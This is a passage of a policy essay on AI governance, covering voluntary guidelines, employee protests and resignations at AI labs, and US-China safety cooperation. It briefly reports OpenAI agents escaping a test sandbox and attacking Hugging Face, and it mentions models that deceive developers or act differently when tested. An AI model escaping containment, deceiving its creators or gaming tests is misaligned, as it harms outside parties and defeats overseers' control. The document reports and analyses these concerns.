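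Reporters noticed the deletion immediately because the old text was so specific. But Google had made the promise to the public in general, and could withdraw it without paying compensation or getting consent from anyone, including regulators. Nobody outside the company can tell how many weapons projects it turned down while the pledge lasted, so the pledge may have had more effect than its withdrawal suggests.

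### A model of voluntary guidelines

By 2019 researchers had counted 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, most with no means of enforcement. LaCroix and Mohseni used a mathematical model to study when people would follow such guidelines anyway.

In the model, 100 researchers form random groups, which could represent laboratories. Each researcher starts with an endowment of 1 and decides whether to pay a cost c to follow a guideline. If enough members of a group follow it, the group is safe. If too few do, there is a probability r that everyone in the group loses a fraction m of their endowment. From time to time, one researcher compares results with another and tends to copy them if they are doing better.

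Following the guideline protects a researcher only when her choice takes the group over the threshold. It therefore pays when the chance of making that difference, multiplied by r × m, is greater than c. Suppose that half of each group must follow the guideline, half of all researchers currently do, and r × m is 0.5. The formulas then give these results:

| Group size | Chance that her choice decides the outcome | Expected benefit | Worth a cost of 0.10? | Worth a cost of 0.05? |
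|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | 0.19 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 17.6% | 0.09 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 8.0% | 0.04 | No | No |

A researcher in a large group can expect the outcome to be the same whatever she does, so she leaves the effort to others. Her contribution is more likely to decide the outcome if the group is small. Making guidelines easier to follow helps because even a small chance of making a difference is then enough to justify following them.

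LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommended starting with small, voluntary groups, whose success others might copy, and offering modest rules one at a time. The 23 Asilomar principles of 2017 instead combined many aims in one document. LaCroix and Mohseni also noted that people respond to the danger they perceive, and suggested that overstating it might do less harm than understating it. Overstating danger seems unwise for scientists, who will find it harder to persuade anyone of a real danger after exaggerating another.

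The advice about small groups fits best where each group suffers only from its own failures, as the model assumes. This is roughly true of a laboratory that mistreats its research participants. But a disaster caused by frontier AI could harm careful laboratories too, so the relevant group includes every developer capable of causing one. That group is fairly small, which should help, but each company would give up far more by showing restraint than a researcher does by completing an ethics checklist.

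The model also assumes that people who promise to follow a guideline keep that promise, and it leaves out rewards and punishments. LaCroix and Mohseni called its results tentative hypotheses that need testing against evidence.

### When a written norm binds

A penalty can make a large difference, as medical journals have shown. In 2004 a group of leading editors announced that they would soon refuse to publish clinical trials that researchers had not entered in a public registry. Until then, a drug company could run several trials and publish only the favourable ones. Between May and October 2005, as the rule took effect, the number of trials in the main American registry rose by 73%, according to Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran the registry.

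That rule was effective because anyone could check whether a trial was in the registry, editors and doctors cared about missing results, and companies needed the journals to convince doctors that their drugs worked. Google's weapons promise lacked only the last of these conditions. Everyone could see the company abandon it, and many employees minded, but they could not impose consequences serious enough to prevent the change.

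NeurIPS (2026) does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it expects safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. For a breach, it can now reject a paper, withdraw one it has already published or inform the researchers' institutions. But reviewers see only the paper, not the laboratory, so they may never learn of a breach. Even if they do, they have to care enough to report it. In most of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern.

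These penalties matter most to academics, whose careers depend on publication. A frontier company can keep its most important work secret, in which case NeurIPS has no paper to reject. The company's employees are best placed to notice when it breaks its own rules.

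## What have AI company employees achieved by protesting or leaving?

An employee who sees her company break its own rules can argue with her manager, organise her colleagues, warn the public or resign. Executives have often ignored these actions, but on a few occasions employees have made a large technology company change course within days or weeks.

### Where employees get their power

Few people know how to train a frontier model, so a company that loses many of them at once cannot continue its work as before. OpenAI's directors faced this risk in November 2023, after they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days.

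The threat was credible because almost all the employees made it together and had somewhere else to work. It also served their financial interests because the dismissal had endangered a planned sale of their shares. A demand for slower development, by contrast, would probably lower the value of those shares. The directors they defeated ran a non-profit with a duty to put humanity's interests ahead of investors' profits, so employees do not always use their power in favour of caution.

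Employees also know things that outsiders don't, such as what an unreleased model did in testing and how much time the safety team had. Confidentiality terms limit what employees can reveal, and companies enforce those terms. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. An employee can still confirm or contradict her company's public statements without revealing secrets.

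People also influence AI companies, less publicly, by choosing where to work. A researcher who turns down OpenAI for Anthropic weakens one company and strengthens the other, and she can tell both companies her reasons.

This power may not last. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A company that needs fewer researchers is harmed less when they leave, so employees who want to bargain over safety may have more influence now than in a few years.

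### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to develop AI that could identify vehicles, people and buildings in drone footage, which analysts had been examining by eye. Google supplied some of the technology and said it was for non-offensive uses only. Many Google employees feared that the software would help the military choose targets.

In spring 2018, Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Project Maven and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. More than 3,000 had signed by early April, and about 4,000 signed in the end, roughly 5% of the workforce. About a dozen resigned.

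On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published the list of forbidden AI applications, which still allowed some military work. The protesters got Google to drop the contract and make a promise, though a weaker one than they wanted, and Google withdrew that promise in 2025.

The protest at Google changed which companies worked on Project Maven but did not stop it. The data analysis company Palantir was among those that took over the work, and in 2024 it won an army contract worth up to $480 million for a system that grew out of the project. Google's departure may have delayed the project, but no public evidence shows by how much.

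Dropping the contract was also fairly cheap. It was worth about $9 million at first, though leaked emails showed that managers hoped for as much as $250 million a year. Google had more reason to worry about losing AI specialists, whom every large technology company was trying to hire.

Later protests at Google achieved less. In 2024 the company fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in 2026 it signed its classified contract with the Pentagon despite its employees' objections.

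### The statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026. It soon had 1,171 signatories, and more than 1,300 by September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Anthropic (Jared Kaplan) and Meta (Shengjia Zhao).

The signatories asked only for American support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They did not set a deadline for the tools, threaten to act if the government ignored them, or ask anyone to slow down immediately. They also did not say how capable AI would have to become before developers should slow down.

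Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, as Stan reported, and Dario Amodei signed it. The Google letter of 2018 was very different, because employees were asking their own chief executive to give up a contract. In 2026 staff and management jointly asked the government to solve a problem that they said no company could solve alone. A demand that Anthropic or OpenAI delay its next model would have been a much harder test of the executives' support, and would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

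One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. A worry is common knowledge when each person has it, knows that the others have it, and knows that they know she has it. In a stag hunt, this alone can change what people do. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

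### The resignations

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He thought that just holding progress at its current pace could be a win. He believed engineers could build the means to do this, but that politicians lacked the will and companies lacked legal protection, since agreeing to slow down together might break competition law. He was pessimistic about building political will while the public could not see what was happening inside the companies, so he went to work on checking them from outside.

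Shaya Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team, left Anthropic at about the same time but did not explain his reasons at length until November.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a series of posts, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully understood what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had understood but were trying to get there first because they trusted nobody else to be responsible.

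Coxon warned about where the race was leading but did not accuse Anthropic of any particular misconduct. In an Axios interview reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but thought the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he gave up money to speak. But he had been there for only four months and had little time to see how the company made decisions.

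Coxon's first post had 172 million views by September 17 (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with a similar warning, had reached about 6 million, according to the blogger paddo (2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Some of the difference came from planned publicity, since the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview minutes before Coxon's posts. But paddo attributes most of it to the people still working at the companies who said Coxon was right.

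Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied within hours, "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks added that the more senior employees were, the more concerned they were, and both he and Hubinger kept their jobs.

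Public agreement of this kind can spread quickly because people differ in how many others must speak before they will. Suppose ten researchers share a fear. One will say so alone, another will once one person has, another once two have, and so on. When the boldest resigns and explains why, all ten end up speaking. If the researcher who needed only one other person to speak first had already left the company, nobody would follow the boldest, and the other eight would stay silent even though their opinions were the same. This may partly explain why similar resignations in 2024 and 2026 had such different effects.

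David Robinson resigned from OpenAI next, and explained why in *The Atlantic* on October 3. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, looking for problems and then fixing them. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow with the systems' capabilities. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and enough layers of backup that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

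OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). These changes improve the existing method, but Robinson's complaint was about the method itself.

### September 12

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12, four days after Coxon resigned. An hour later, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward" but that the details needed work.

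Within nine hours, the heads of four rival AI developers had endorsed the idea of slowing down. Mok thought the messages looked almost coordinated. The next day, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Coxon and Amodei agreed much more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He committed Anthropic unconditionally to only one step, which was to admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access like an employee's. Any limit on speed would depend on other companies and on governments.

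### How much did the staff cause?

Amodei said he changed his mind about slowing down because, since about that summer, AI had been speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He did not cite pressure from employees. He had seen little sense in earlier proposals to slow down because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of advanced AI.

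The order of events partly supports Amodei. Anthropic warned about self-improving AI on June 4, almost eight weeks before the staff statement. Giving outsiders permanent access to a company's internal work also takes preparation, so Anthropic had probably begun planning its commitment before Coxon resigned. But Amodei borrowed the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the staff statement and linked to it. He might also have been reluctant to admit that his employees had pushed him, especially just before a stock market listing.

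The effects of the incident are hard to separate from those of the staff's reaction to it. News readers could have taken it for an ordinary hack that hurt nobody. Benton, Marks and Robinson all cited it as evidence of something worse, with the authority of having worked on the systems. The incident set their warnings apart from those of 2024, which did not slow the industry down, and the warnings made it harder for executives to treat the incident as a technical fault.

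Before Coxon resigned, OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some training while they investigated such incidents, according to Nolan, who attributed the pauses partly to growing concern among researchers. But staff did not get OpenAI to stop building larger models that summer. The company told reporters that on August 28 it had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

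All four executives had commercial reasons to welcome a joint slowdown. The leading company would keep its lead if everyone slowed down equally, and the others could catch up if the leader slowed down more. Karpf argued that every one of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's listing may not have been much of a sacrifice, since Nolan had reported three days earlier that the listing was already slipping towards 2027.

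Endorsing Amodei's essay therefore required little sacrifice, so the endorsements should not be counted as concessions that employees had won. It would be much better evidence of employees' power if a company delayed a valuable product at their request while its rivals went ahead. The closest case is OpenAI's decision in late September to shelve its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it failed safety tests. Robinson's essay appeared after that decision, so it could not have been the cause, and there is no public record of a demand from the staff as a whole. But employees did design and run the tests.

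The most likely reading is that employees affected when the executives spoke and how many people listened, and made it harder to dismiss the danger as marketing. There is much weaker evidence that they changed how fast any company built AI.

### Do recruits make rivals safer?

Job candidates could also influence the companies they turned down. In November, Amodei described how Anthropic's race to the top is supposed to work through hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. "Almost without fail", he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so.

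The mechanism is plausible, because a company that keeps losing good candidates for the same reason can fix the problem that drives them away. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and in that passage he does not say what X was, which companies copied it or how soon. A rival may also discount what recruits say if it knows that Anthropic asks them to say it.

Some independent evidence suggests that Anthropic attracts staff. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. The ratio does not show why they moved, and their reasons may have included pay, colleagues or the company's prospects.

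Some practices have spread. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, followed by Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. This order is consistent with rivals copying Anthropic, but the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to write them at a second summit in Seoul. Public evidence doesn't show how much of the spread was due to job candidates and how much to governments, and there seems to be no independent study of the hiring claim.

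Companies can also follow each other in weakening their safety commitments. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Google and OpenAI accepted Pentagon terms like those Anthropic had refused.

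Competition for staff can encourage companies to take cheap or moderately expensive precautions, but it is unlikely to persuade a company to fall behind its rivals. A calculation with invented figures suggests why. Suppose publishing safety tests costs a company $20 million a year and helps it hire ten researchers, each worth $5 million a year to it. A company that copies the practice then gains $30 million a year. If a six-month delay costs $2 billion, it would have to attract 400 such researchers to pay for itself within a year.

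EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports Zarkesh's argument that Anthropic's standards may have little effect on competitors who do not trust it or talk to it. Amodei admits that although Anthropic has more influence over rivals when it leads, leading also speeds up the field.

### Staying or leaving

Whether a worried researcher should quit depends on what she does at the company and who would replace her. The table uses invented numbers for four researchers. A positive number means the work makes AI safer, and a negative number means it makes AI more dangerous by speeding up the race. "Capabilities" research makes models more powerful. Each researcher also does a little harm because her reputation makes the company look more respectable. The value of staying is her contribution minus her replacement's, with that harm included.

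| Researcher | Her work | Her replacement's work | Her good name | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, easy to replace | +10 | +8 | −1 | +1 |
| Safety, hard to replace | +10 | +3 | −1 | +6 |
| Capabilities, easy to replace | −10 | −8 | −1 | −3 |
| Capabilities, hard to replace | −10 | −3 | −1 | −8 |

If each of them could contribute 4 by working somewhere else, such as METR, only the safety researcher who is hard to replace should stay. Rare talent is a reason for a safety researcher to stay but for a capabilities researcher to leave. The common defence of staying, that somebody worse would take the job, is weak for a capabilities researcher because a less able successor would slow the company down. The successor would have to be much less careful for the added risk to outweigh the benefit of that slowdown.

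The minus signs for capabilities work are the most disputable part of the table. Someone who thinks the world is safer when a careful company leads would change them to plus signs, at least for that company. Many people at Anthropic have held that view, including Zarkesh when he joined in 2024.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh explains how he came to worry about the belief that his company was the one most likely to do good. That belief creates an altruistic case for keeping the company ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing forward as desirable. Zarkesh still believes that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he objects that Anthropic's good intentions had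 become a reason to race.

Amodei, however, says that Anthropic repeatedly gave up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. The two accounts could both be accurate, because a company can make real sacrifices and still refuse any that would make it fall behind the leading companies.

Safety research is not always entirely beneficial either. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. The method made models better at following instructions, but it also helped turn a research system into ChatGPT, which set off much of the present race.

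The harm employees do by lending a company their good reputation is harder to estimate. The public learned about the risks of OpenAI's products from Robinson's reports, which may also have reassured customers that someone careful was in charge. An employee who speaks as bluntly as Hubinger gives less false reassurance than one who stays silent, but some people will still conclude from his staying that the danger can't be so bad.

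Hubinger's post had 42.7 million views, about a quarter as many as Coxon's. It was striking because he still worked at Anthropic and led the relevant research, but he wrote it in reply to Coxon's resignation. Neither would have achieved as much alone, because the resignation drew the public's attention and the reply from a current employee made the message more credible.

The effect of leaving also depends on where the employee goes. Benton went to an organisation that inspects AI companies, whereas the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic created another competitor. If a worried researcher moves to a rival, the race may continue at the same speed, with one company slightly weaker and another slightly stronger.

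### Bengio's appeal

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio addressed an open letter to researchers who had trained under him or learned from his work. He told them that if they truly prioritised safety, it was time to leave the frontier companies. He did not condemn people who stayed, but asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to take part in an effort that might be "pushing humanity towards the brink".

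Bengio thinks AI companies' safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of making "the next model easier to ship". He had just briefed the United Nations Security Council, where Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his. But he did not think the heads of the companies were acting as if they believed they had a choice, and he did not expect enough regulation in time. So he looked to the researchers, who could refuse to take part and work on safer kinds of AI elsewhere.

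One such place is LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded. He wrote that groups like it lack "time, and people like you", so he was recruiting as well as advising. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to read it with the same caution as Amodei's claims about Anthropic.

No frontier company employee seems to have published a detailed reply, but several could be drawn from the arguments for staying. The most damaging is that the researchers who care most about safety are the most likely to answer a call addressed to people who prioritise safety, while their colleagues who care less would stay. A company could then lose many of the people who test its models and keep nearly everyone who makes them more powerful, so it would build AI almost as fast but with less care.

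Another reply is that tests by insiders sometimes stop a launch, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can criticise a model after its release, but someone has to examine it beforehand. Bengio could answer that shelving one model does not mean the race has slowed, and that the company could still ignore the next failed test. Companies could publish how often their safety teams have delayed launches, and for how long, which would be better evidence than either side has offered.

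Amodei's broader argument also counts against leaving. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, including which safeguards they choose and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. If so, careful people should be where those choices are made. This is persuasive for an employee whose objections can change a decision, but much less so for one who regularly objects and loses, because her company benefits from her work and reputation without following her advice.

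Bengio was writing to all the employees, so the claim that any one of them is replaceable is a weaker objection to his argument than it first seems. Suppose a company has 100 capabilities researchers and could find 20 suitable replacements. It can fill every post if 15 leave, but if 60 leave, 40 posts stay empty and it has to slow down or change its policy. Each of the 60 may have stayed until then because she correctly believed that leaving on her own would achieve nothing.

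Employees who consider leaving face a collective action problem much like the one among companies. A researcher could avoid part of it by promising to leave only if a certain number of colleagues did too. OpenAI's staff made a similar joint threat to leave in 2023, which was credible because Microsoft had promised them jobs. Most of the capabilities researchers whose departure would slow a company down would find work most easily at another frontier company, and that rival's gain would cancel much of the effect. A walkout would slow the race only if they could work somewhere other than a rival, or if employees at several companies left together.

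## Can American and Chinese scientists cooperate despite the rivalry?

If researchers walked out of every American frontier company at once, developers in China could carry on. Researchers who want everyone to slow down therefore need some contact with their Chinese counterparts. Their contact is regular but narrow. A small group of senior scientists meets about once a year, larger groups write joint reports, and the two governments have had an official dialogue since September 2026.

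### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who work in North America, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, started a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang was once president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares these unofficial talks with the Pugwash conferences.

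At the first meeting, the participants asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross. According to Silicon UK, one red line forbids systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", and others cover serious cyberattacks and deceiving the system's creators. The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended, found "remarkable agreement".

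Another of the Beijing red lines bears directly on the race: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A company whose models design their own successors could comply if a manager had approved the project, even if nobody checked the individual steps. The line therefore rules out a runaway system, but two companies could race towards automated research without crossing it.

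In Venice that September, the scientists urged countries to prepare together for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned about systems that deceive their developers. The fifth and latest meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from April 17 to 19, 2026. It focused on attacks by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The scientists predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could.

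*Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), published in full by Tsinghua University, gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. It calls on governments and developers to agree on levels of cyberattack ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

The London statement was probably easier to agree on because neither country threatens the other by defending itself against terrorists. Its recommendations would also restrict developers less than a slowdown would. A company that delays a release can keep training the next model, so two countries could follow every recommendation and still race each other.

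No government appears to have turned an IDAIS statement into law, and no frontier company has publicly committed a third of its research budget to safety. Two months after the Beijing meeting, the Chinese company Zhipu joined Western developers at the Seoul summit in promising to define intolerable risks. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework with its own red lines. Both steps resemble what the scientists had asked for, but governments had already been pressing companies for such policies. In the United States, the closest measure to the London proposal is a June 2026 executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. The London signatories had said that voluntary measures would not be enough.

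### Singapore, the safety report and the UN panel

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what safety researchers should study. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, and Zhang helped lead the work, and staff from several American frontier companies took part. The resulting Singapore Consensus divides the field into measuring risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems already in use. It also points out that rivals can share safety research out of self-interest, as competing aircraft makers do with safety information. Singapore's government hosted the meeting and promoted the document, but there is no public sign that Washington or Beijing has funded research because of it.

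While the Singapore Consensus deals with research priorities, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) brings together what more than 100 experts know about the abilities and dangers of general-purpose AI. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated an adviser. These advisers include Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the report's other contributors include Yao and Zhang. The United States backed the first edition but nominated nobody for this one, although many American scientists contributed.

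The United States also voted against appointing the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whom the General Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The Chinese members are Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the panel's first report to governments in Geneva in July. The panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

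Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. That makes it easier for rivals to sign the same text, but leaves governments with nothing specific to accept or refuse. The working-level official the United States sent to Geneva spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's own World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that people who followed these meetings saw growing agreement about what the risks are. There is much less agreement about where governments should discuss them.

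### What leading Chinese scientists say

Several of the Chinese scientists in these groups describe the danger as starkly as Bengio does. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Zeng telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. In 2024 Zeng said that a superintelligence might "see humans as humans see ants". Yao warned in June 2025, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Xiao Qian, who was sceptical of Amodei's motives, has also argued for rebuilding trust between the two countries to deal with existential risks.

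MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it had a reason to pick encouraging quotations. But the scientists have also put their names to longer texts. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* that Yao, Xue and Zhang helped write, said that companies were racing to match human abilities and that safety research was lagging. Zeng signed the 2023 open letter that asked all laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that people can build it safely.

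These are requests for everyone to hold back together, not for Chinese companies to hold back first. Likewise, nobody who signed *Pacing the Frontier* offered to hold back before others did.

Xue, Zeng and Yao also help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control", so the scientists can discuss that danger without contradicting their government. Other subjects are harder to discuss. The China scholar Jeffrey Ding said in The Christian Science Monitor's 2019 article *In race to dominate AI, US researchers debate collaboration with China* that debate about using face recognition against minorities was "completely off limits" for Chinese AI scientists. The joint statements therefore probably reflect sincere beliefs, but only about dangers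 that both governments allow their scientists to discuss, so they don't show agreement about AI as a whole.

Chinese media covered the July 2026 staff statement within a day. The business news outlet Yicai ran a neutral, one-paragraph report by Lü (2026), *超千名全球AI从业者联名请求美政府支持国际合作，建立AI“刹车”机制*. Its headline uses the word "brake", which is stronger than "pacing", but the text accurately explains that no company or country wanted to slow down alone.

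A longer commentary, Huxiu's *刚刚，来自Anthropic和OpenAI的1100名研究员联合起来向全人类发出了警告。* (2026), called the situation a typical collective action problem. Its author suspected that licences and mandatory tests would help the largest companies, which could best afford them. The author still did not think self-interest explained the statement, because individuals had signed it and it made a specific claim about automated research.

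The two articles are much friendlier than the official reaction to Amodei's essay seven weeks later, though they cannot represent all Chinese coverage. Chinese readers can evidently read a call to slow down without taking it as an attack, at least when it doesn't include a demand for chip controls, as Amodei's did.

### Which research can rivals share?

Sharing safety research can carry risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, examines whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by spying. They thought shared testing procedures and verification methods were among the most promising areas. The table applies the same questions to five kinds of research.

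| Research | What both sides gain | How it could help a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model evades human control | Fewer accidents that cross borders | Little, unless developers train models to pass the test |
| Keeping a model contained during tests | Fewer escapes into other people's systems | Reports of past escapes reveal weak points |
| Testing skill at cyberattacks or bioweapons | Agreed warning levels | The questions and answers can serve as instructions |
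| Training models to do what people intend | Fewer dangerous failures | Better products and more dependable weapons |
| Protecting models from theft | Fewer stolen models in criminal hands | Spies learn how the defences work |

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, favours starting near the top of this list. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he suggested exchanges on loss of control, on models that may behave differently when they recognise a test, and on sandboxes, the sealed computer environments where developers test risky models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping such an environment, and the harm would have fallen on China if they had attacked a Chinese hospital instead.

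Cooperation is hardest on training models to do what people intend. ChatGPT, for example, was trained with a method that came partly from safety research. Armies and customers both want a system that reliably obeys, so this work can't be cleanly separated from commercial or military development. Scientists can publish general findings, but a company will not give a rival its best training methods.

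Cooperation also depends on how detailed the exchange is. Two laboratories could each test their own models with secret questions about pathogens and tell each other only what score would make them delay a release. This would reveal nothing useful for a weapon, but neither laboratory could be sure that the other's questions were hard enough, and the more detail they exchanged to settle that doubt, the more they would give away. Jeffrey Ding has found a similar difficulty in the history of nuclear safety technology. A country can explain a simple safety device to a rival in general terms, but with a complicated one their engineers have to work closely together, which risks exposing the weapon it protects.

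### Visas, sanctions and suspicion

American export controls generally exempt published research and do not forbid scientists to talk to each other. However, they limit the computing power Chinese researchers can use to test large models, including for safety. They can also require an American company to get a licence before showing unpublished technical details to a Chinese citizen, even inside the United States. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again, including for foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

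Travel is difficult in both directions. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it links to the Chinese military. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 science and engineering graduate students a year. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear they would reveal secrets. Some DeepSeek staff reportedly had to hand in their passports.

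The Chinese limits most affect people who work on frontier models. Professors such as Yao can fly to London and sign a statement, while an engineer who trains DeepSeek's models may be unable to go. American engineers are not much freer, since their confidentiality terms forbid them to discuss most of what they know. The two countries' eminent academics therefore have better contact with each other than do the engineers whose work worries them.

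Conferences used to fill part of this gap because anyone with a good enough paper could attend. The NeurIPS dispute of 2026 showed how quickly a sanctions rule can interfere with that.

Suspicion of Chinese partners has some basis. The Australian researcher Alex Joske estimated that China had sent about 500 military scientists to American universities since 2007, some of whom hid who they worked for. The Christian Science Monitor reported that academics at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had co-written papers on methods useful for surveillance with researchers from a Chinese military university.

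But suspicion has also fallen on people who did nothing wrong. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. It led to charges against a number of academics, and prosecutors later dropped several of them. In the winter of 2021–22, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of those surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The survey covered all fields, not just AI, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The results still matter for cooperation because these scientists are the best able to work with colleagues in both countries.

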